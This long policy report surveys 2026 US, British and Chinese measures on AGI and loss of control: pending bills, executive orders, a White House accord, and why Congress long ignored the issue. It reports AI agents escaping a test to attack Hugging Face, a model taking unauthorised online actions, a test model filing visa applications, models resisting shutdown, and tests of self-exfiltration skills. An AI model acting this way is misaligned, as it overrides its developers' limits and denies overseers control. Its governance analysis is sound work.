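CAISI needs time to prepare. Lau and colleagues report that it has a small budget and that its director left in July after three months in the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised another plan for compulsory CAISI tests because the plan would have let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, models could have been released without complete tests. Without such a deadline, a shortage of testers would hold up every release.

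But some measures could start without delay. Companies could begin reporting the figures in the Whitesides-Harrigan bill within months, since Anthropic already collects similar ones, and a waiting period needs few inspectors. The emergency power only partly covers the interval, because people may not recognise a steady increase in automated research as an emergency until it is far advanced.

### Khanna's planned ban

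California Democrat Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

The agency would license the training of models as well as their deployment, so companies would need permission much earlier than under the MONITOR Act. Independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches could face criminal penalties, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

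Khanna shared a summary with CNBC in late September, but no bill text seems to have appeared since. The wording will determine whether the ban covers the partly automated research that Anthropic already does.

### Objections to licensing

Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to understand the technology, and that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", Common Dreams reports. The bills, however, would have specialists rather than members of Congress judge the models. Amodei, who runs one of the companies, wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

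Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. Schiff himself warned against regulation that locks in monopolies. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, would concentrate power in a few developers. Many of the signatories profit from open models, but they have a point. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would not help those that build on a large open model the regulator refused to approve. However, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so advance approval is especially useful for open models.

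The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators over the MONITOR Act's private organisations.

### Objections to slowing down

Opponents of pacing expect China to take the lead if American companies slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that Chinese companies would have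 less to copy or steal if American models were weaker.

The argument is plausible but depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A one-year slowdown would be longer than China's current lag, so the United States would keep its lead only if Chinese labs slowed down too. ChinaTalk is more confident about rules that delay a model's release, but such rules do not slow companies' internal development of capabilities.

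Other critics think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar responded to Amodei's proposals by repeating that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. Larsen and Dean want to slow AI down with a cap, but write that the year gained would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to put a more durable policy in place.

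### Where the bills stand

| Measure | What it would do about self-improvement | Strongest treatment | Status on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Track it with voluntary data | Order to study or test | Introduced in August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Allow shutdown orders for some commercial systems | Binding duty | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
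| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | Binding duty | Announced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Allow limits on growth and require human oversight | Binding duty | Discussion draft |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban it until safeguards exist | Binding ban | Planned; summary only |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before January 3, when pending bills will lapse. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will have more influence over what the next House takes up. Lawmakers still disagree about which ideas belong in a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

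*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

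## National AI programmes and what they say about AGI

Governments can act on AGI through plans, orders and research institutes before any bill passes. The American, British and Chinese governments have all addressed AI systems that escape human control, but mostly in voluntary pledges, research programmes and guidance. Their statements also do not reliably predict their actions. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but two weeks later he signed an accord on keeping AI models out of systems they are not meant to enter. British ministers promised binding rules and then postponed them.

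### American policy up to June 2026

The Trump administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race* and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's first aim is to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape".

The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in a passage on research, which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It concedes that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. It calls for a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how models work internally and how to control them. CSET also links this research to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in national security. The same research could help developers whose models resist shutdown, though that is a different problem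 from an army being unable to predict its software. Elsewhere, the plan tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including catastrophic ones such as help with weapons.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening links American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". Trump directed several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws, and states that had them could lose some federal funding, including broadband grants. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), the administration's reason was competition with China, which was also the reason given by supporters of preemption in Congress.

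The order does not mention AGI but could still affect how states deal with it. David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, promised to spare state laws on children's online safety, but his promise did not cover laws like California's SB 53, which deals with models that evade control. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order cannot block states, and events have so far supported him. New York finalised its law on catastrophic risk three months later, and Illinois enacted one in July. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the order could not do, without creating a new federal AI regulator.

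By June, officials were worried about how well new models could hack. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of an order on the subject because he feared it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). He signed a revised version on June 2.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. They do not have to take part, and one clause states that nothing in that section of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

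Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off policy. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) more accurately described a policy about cybersecurity and national security, with AI safety as a secondary concern. The order never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Its tests measure whether a model can hack, but the attack on Hugging Face the following month raised the separate question of whether a model will hack without being asked. The order also tells prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes" AI to break into computers, which applies more clearly to a criminal using a chatbot than to a company whose agents have escaped from a test.

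The order ruled out compulsory approval for new models, but later that month the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's new models off the market.

### The hoax, the accord and the SI Force

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. Two days later Trump replied with six posts on his Truth Social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He also argued that the United States must not lose the AI race to China. He did not explain why a system that Amodei's own staff had trouble controlling would be safe under American control.

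A week later, Trump acknowledged that there could be some danger. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". In another post, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, he said the existing criminal and civil justice system could easily deal with anything bad.

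This is a reasonable response to fraud or hacking by people but a weak one to loss of control, because courts usually act after the damage is done and criminal law generally requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The Justice Department has set up an AI task force, announced on November 5. Its founding memorandum lists as targets foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company whose model escaped might fall into the last category, but only if the company itself had broken a law.

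On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and in documents other than statutes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced this as the start of an era. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as AI for now, and that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, which includes ordinary software such as spam filters.

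The same day six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The text is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems;
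- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The first item in the accord describes what OpenAI's agents did in July. It covers training as well as release, which the June order does not. Two weeks after Trump dismissed the takeover warnings, his administration had a text on models acting beyond their instructions. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no other force. The accord suggests only that turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

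On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump also praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing".

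The force sounded stricter than the president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification or failure to take responsibility. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

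The force has 120 days from that meeting, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its charter reportedly allows it to consider requiring companies to tell the government about security breaches and cases where someone gets around a model's safeguards. The charter also covers the consequences of overregulation (UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*).

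Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, said officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he opposed slowing down because rivals abroad would carry on. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the new role had, or whether it included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

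The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the force and the six companies agreed on some. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the controls will "monitor the alignment of models". Alignment is a central concern of the people whose warnings Trump had called a hoax.

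The companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies choose their own auditors, and a signatory that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so they have no deadlines. The FTC can act against companies that mislead the public, so a company that announced an audit and never held one might face action, but that case would be about deception and would not require anyone to fix an unsafe model.

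### Britain: a promised law and a research institute

British governments have been much more willing than Trump to accept the warnings. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China also supported, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not refer to AGI by name or commit its supporters to any rules.

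Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for those developers, but the bills announced with it did not include one on AI. Neither text explains what the rules would guard against, so both count as silent on AGI, even though the companies they refer to are trying to build it.

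Ministers then postponed the legislation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month the government also renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, as the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

The institute nevertheless kept working on loss of control. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and getting its own weights out of a developer's network. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on such tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The tests used simplified settings, and a model that passes each one may still fail to complete the steps in sequence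 against real defences. The institute also launched the Alignment Project, with an initial £15 million, to pay outside researchers to study how to keep advanced AI under control.

This work has no basis in statute. The institute tests unreleased models when developers let it, but it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers may share more with a body that cannot punish them, and the institute reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised online actions in August 2026. But a developer with something to hide can refuse access. The foreign secretary endorsed the companies' warnings at the UN Security Council, so the lack of a law is harder to explain than it would be for a government that considered those warnings a hoax.

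### China: frank guidance, rules about content

In April 2023, the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo told officials to value the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and guard against its risks. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and the Politburo may have meant either.

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. No American plan or order of the period is as blunt about the danger. The framework's revised version of September 2025 made preventing loss of control part of its basic principles. It also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons beyond anyone's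 control.

The framework is voluntary, and the binding rules mostly concern the content AI produces for the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and development not offered to the public, which is where a dangerous model would first appear. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not mention loss of control.

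The government explains this balance in the Interim Measures, which give equal weight to development and security. Security often means protection from foreigners and from disorder. RTL Today reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and singled out two American models for their hacking abilities. His warning was about misuse by an enemy and did not mention Chinese models escaping their developers' control. Chinese regulators often issue guidance first and turn parts of it into standards later, so the framework may be a better guide to future rules than to present ones.

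### The programmes side by side

| Document | How it treats AGI | What it does about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Describes harm | Orders research and tests |
| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Neither names nor describes | Nothing |
| US order on model sharing, June 2026 | Describes harm, if hacking of critical infrastructure counts | Orders tests of models that companies volunteer |
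| White House Accord, September 2026 | Describes models gaining unintended access; "super intelligence" here means all AI | Voluntary pledges |
| British King's Speech, July 2024 | Neither names nor describes | Promises a law on powerful models |
| Chinese framework, 2024 and 2025 | Describes loss of control | Recommends safeguards |
| Chinese Interim Measures, 2023 | Neither names nor describes | Binding duties on other subjects |

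Suppose an agent breaks out of a company's internal test and enters a hospital's network, but the company stops it before anyone is hurt. In the United States, a company that signed the accord would have broken its pledge to prevent this, and the SI Force would expect to hear about it quickly. But the accord sets no penalty, and the June order would not apply unless the company had already volunteered the model. In Britain, the company could choose whether to tell the AI Security Institute. The Chinese Interim Measures would not cover a model still in the laboratory, though the hospital might have to report the intrusion under general cybersecurity rules. The authorities in all three countries could investigate the break-in as they would any other, but none of these programmes would require the developer to show that its next test was safer.

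## Why most AI bills leave AGI out

In the two years to January 2025, members of Congress introduced at least 150 bills about AI. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort them by main subject. The largest group, 71 bills, dealt with responsible and ethical AI, and the next largest, 24, with national security. The researchers also interviewed members of Congress, their staff and people in the industry. These interviews are the best evidence on why Congress did so little, but they covered AI policy in general and took place before the events of 2026.

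Drafters can leave AGI out of a bill deliberately or because they didn't think of it. The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control without using the term "AGI", so its drafters knew about the danger and chose other words. The sponsor of a bill on deepfakes may never have considered AGI.

The reasons Congress doesn't pass such bills may not explain why members don't write them. Any member can introduce a bill on any subject, so a hostile committee chair or a rich opponent can stop a bill but cannot prevent someone from writing it.

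### Definitions and drafting choices

Anyone who writes "AGI" into a law has to say which systems the term covers, and even AI companies find this hard. In June 2025, contract talks between Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly stuck on the definition of AGI. According to Transformer, the two companies were considering using "superintelligence" instead.

The difficulty of defining AGI is a good explanation for why most bills don't use the term, but not for why they leave out the subject, because lawmakers can address it without a definition. California's SB 53 covers a model that evades its developer's control without saying how intelligent the model must be, and the defence act of 2025 uses the term AGI without defining it.

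Some drafters leave AGI out because they prefer to regulate risks. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, so he did not omit AGI through ignorance. The press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill a "risk-based framework".

Most of the industry people whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as lending or medicine, and not for the underlying models. One of them, a former official who had moved to a company's regulatory affairs team, recalled that several senators had wanted to "regulate the algorithms" and that the company told them to regulate the use case instead. In December 2024 a House task force on AI also recommended regulating AI sector by sector.

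A rule about how AI is used applies when an employer ranks job applicants with it or a hospital relies on it for a diagnosis, but not when an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory, because nobody is using that model yet. A committee that adopts this approach may therefore exclude the main dangers of AGI without discussing them.

### Doubt and inattention

Some people who advise Congress do not think AGI will be a catastrophe. Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told a House roundtable in April 2026, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted the government to pay for serious safety research (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Some researchers reject the whole idea of AGI.

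Others doubt the people giving the warnings. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, shared posts questioning whether he was coordinating with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Coxon said the decision was his own.

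Firm disbelief seems to be less common than inattention, however. In May and June 2023, a researcher who writes as Orpheus, then working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff on his own initiative and with the Center's approval. In Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he recalls expecting staffers to dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction. Many found it plausible, and some were already worried, but they were glad someone else was thinking about it and didn't plan to do so themselves. About one office in ten was considering a role in AI legislation. Orpheus met only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill.

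Staffers tend to be polite to visitors, and those who answered his emails already worked on technology, so the average office was probably even less engaged. AGI was one of perhaps a hundred subjects on a staffer's list, and none of this sounds like a decision to keep it out of a bill.

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, briefed more than 70 British legislators between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that if a company's project became too dangerous, its board would stop it.

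Yet one in three of the legislators she met agreed to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk. Legislators who accept a briefing are more open to persuasion than those who ignore the invitation, but if they had firmly disbelieved in the risk, they would not have been persuaded so easily. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, and it still described most decision-makers as unaware of the danger.

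Some of those who knew about the danger also played it down, and lawmakers are unlikely to write bills about one that expert witnesses mention only in passing. Orpheus rarely emphasised loss of control or superintelligence, and later thought he should have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, accuses Anthropic's Jack Clark of having "constantly pulled back from the brink" when he testified in June 2025.

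### Victims and voters

Nobody can yet testify as a victim of AGI, whereas a member of Congress who wants a law on chatbots can invite a bereaved parent. In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal held a hearing on surveillance and AI where one of the witnesses was a mother whose son had died after following ChatGPT's advice.

Congress also finds it easier to repair damage than to prevent it. One staffer told Carvão and colleagues that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports a complaint by Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, that Congress waited for documented harm from social media and then did the same with AI.

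Even members who worry about AI mostly raise present problems. At the April 2026 roundtable they asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, faked pornographic images, and AI's energy use. Frank Pallone is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the FRONTIER Act is pending. In late July, at about the time OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote to SpaceX's AI business about pollution from its data centres. According to the Lewistown Sentinel (2026), he warned that the country might need a moratorium on data centres to hold down power bills and protect air and water.

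Voters notice a higher electricity bill, and legislators respond to voters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that politicians say they lead but typically "follow where the voters are" (*What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, 2026).

This explains well what most AI bills are about, but less well why so few of them deal with AGI, because a Congress that produced 150 bills had room for several on AGI. Concern about present harms also does not rule out concern about future ones. At her hearing, Jayapal also cited researchers and chief executives who fear human extinction, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. At the April roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

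### Technical knowledge

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff often come to him with only the instruction that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which was founded in 1972 and wrote about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it during a drive for smaller government. The Government Accountability Office has since built a technology team of more than 100 people, but Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes a specialist on Congress who does not consider the team a full replacement. AI companies now provide much of the missing expertise through briefings.

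Carvão and colleagues blame a lack of political will and of agreement on what good rules would look like, rather than ignorance. They point out that staff can get help from agencies, congressional researchers and outside experts. Both accounts can be right if a few offices hold most of the expertise, since those offices were probably the most likely to agree to an interview about AI policy.

Lack of knowledge could well keep an ordinary member from writing anything on AGI, but it does not explain the choices of specialists like Obernolte, whose bill also omits the term.

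### Committee jurisdiction

A broad AI bill can fall under so many committees that it becomes almost impossible to advance. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They therefore split it into 11 bills, Saxena reports. In the summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". An earlier package he wrote with Ted Lieu also needed votes in several committees, according to PYMNTS (2026).

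Splitting a package of bills lets the least controversial parts go ahead. The House Science Committee approved the LIFT AI Act, a bill on AI education, 34 to 1. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, went separately to Energy and Commerce, and Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

A select committee on AI could bring these subjects together. Obernolte was asking for one in February 2025, according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025), and Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, took up the idea in 2026. But members of existing committees would have to give up some of their power. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the proposal in November to protect their jurisdictions.

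Committee jurisdiction does much more to explain why AI bills are delayed than why they leave AGI out. A bill that deals only with AGI can go to a single committee, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill did in the Senate, and still fail to advance. Congress also enacted only about 3% of all bills in 2023 and 2024, compared with 7% in each of the two previous Congresses, so some AI bills would have failed regardless of their content.

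### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies can discourage a bill by opposing it in private or by spending money against its sponsor. One congressional staffer told Carvão and colleagues that bills rarely pass "over the wishes of major actors", and a Senate policy adviser thought industry's support or opposition might be the most important factor. A former Senate staffer said doing nothing suited the companies. People in the industry disputed this, and many wanted clear federal standards.

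Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them, according to disclosures cited by Transformer. The totals for Meta and Google cover many subjects besides AI, and none of the figures show which clauses a company wanted to remove.

Campaign money is easier to connect to safety rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, launched in 2025 and had $100 million to spend. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. When Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026, the group spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. These figures appear in Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* and come from a review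 of campaign-finance records by The Lever, an investigative news outlet.

Other members could easily take that as a warning. But the review also found that AI-linked donors had given outsized support to the five Democrats on the party's House commission on AI. One of them, Lieu, later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and another, Pallone, has threatened the data-centre moratorium. The donations evidently did not keep either man silent, though the money may have influenced details that no public record shows.

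Industry spending does not always succeed. In June 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate then rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 the industry's political groups mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out.

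Public lobbying has mainly concerned what bills would require companies to do. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) collects objections to Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. A trade group complained about audits and data-sharing, while unions and a conservative Republican attacked the preemption of state laws. None of the objections concerned AGI. Lobbying therefore probably explains why the duties in bills are weak, as it did with SB 1047, better than it explains why bills leave out the term "AGI".

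### Fear of losing to China

Many members of Congress worry that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. A House staffer described to Carvão and colleagues the fear of looking back in three years and finding that China had far surpassed the United States. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, says the country is "locked in a race with China", according to the committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*. He has had the power to decide whether the FRONTIER Act gets a hearing.

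Competition with China makes lawmakers reluctant to restrict AGI, but it has also put AGI into official texts. In 2024, the US-China commission called for a race to AGI, and one of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". S. 2604, the bill to prepare the Pentagon for AGI, had a similar motive.

The argument against safety rules that Liccardo hears most often is about China. He plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

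### What changed in 2026

These obstacles were all still in place when members of Congress began writing bills about AGI, so they probably weren't what had kept members from doing so earlier. Definition was still a problem, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks of announcing their ban. Committees kept their jurisdictions, the industry had a new $100 million super PAC, and Trump still argued that the United States had to beat China. These obstacles may still stop the bills from passing.

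Politicians became somewhat less doubtful about the risks of AGI and much more attentive to them. Cruz was suspicious of Coxon, but he said on television in September, "This is scary stuff". Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Researchers had testified since 2023, but few members sit on the committees that invited them.

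AI companies also changed their public position. On September 9, OpenAI urged several congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). That made it safer for members of Congress to propose rules, although Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and other companies have at times privately warned against steps they consider too burdensome.

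The order of events narrows down what might have caused the change:

| Date in 2026 | Possible cause | Measure announced or published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 4 | | Draft of the Great American AI Act |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | |
| July 23 | | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 28 | Company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| August 29 | | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act |
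| September 3 | | Summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| September 8 to 12 | Coxon resigns, OpenAI lobbies for a law, Amodei calls for a slowdown | Press reports on Senate talks |
| November 3 | Democrats win both chambers | |
| November 19 | | Outline of the SAFE AI Act and summary of the revised FRONTIER Act |
| December 2 and 3 | | Draft of the SAFE AI Act and announcement of the MONITOR Act |

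The July incidents best match the kind of rupture that the staffer had described to Carvão and colleagues. The bills on self-improving AI and superintelligence followed within about six weeks. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation of the attack and sent Altman 16 questions about it.

But some of this work began before OpenAI's disclosure. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft nearly seven weeks before it, and Lieu and his co-sponsor are unlikely to have written the AI Kill Switch Act in the two days after it. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had included superintelligence in a bill in September 2025, and Raja Krishnamoorthi was already working on an AGI Safety Act in June 2025.

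Warnings from inside the companies probably made the response much larger. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the Senate talks between Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks. This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, though the sources are unnamed. But according to Cruz, the senators were aiming at biological and nuclear threats, whereas Coxon had warned about a race to build self-improving AI. Coxon's resignation also cannot have prompted the Sanders-Casar ban, which the sponsors had announced five days earlier.

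Public opinion explains the timing less well, because voters already favoured regulation. In 2023 polling cited by Carvão and colleagues, 64% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats supported President Biden's order on AI, yet Congress passed no AI safety law. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, according to AP. Voters may now care more about the issue. Foster says AI is consistently one of the top issues that voters raise with him, and often the first.

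The midterm results came too late to explain the summer's bills. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in December, after the election, but he had called for similar rules in September. The approaching election could still have had an effect, since a member who faced voters in November had good reason to announce an AI bill in September.

The dates alone don't show which of these causes mattered most. OpenAI's disclosure, the employees' statement, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came within eight weeks, and each drew attention to the others. Only a few members of Congress led these bills, so one senator's personal interest could explain much of the change. Some of it might have happened anyway. A policy adviser told Carvão and colleagues that an idea usually takes two to five years to mature in Congress, which would mean that ideas from the 2023 hearings would be ready between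 2025 and 2028.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The question asked about the two together, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity prices rather than superintelligence.

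Many of the investigations that lawmakers have promised concern matters other than AGI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list whose latest entries include Google's treatment of schools, Nvidia's chip exports and the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance technology. The Democrats' agenda also includes AI companies' failures to disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

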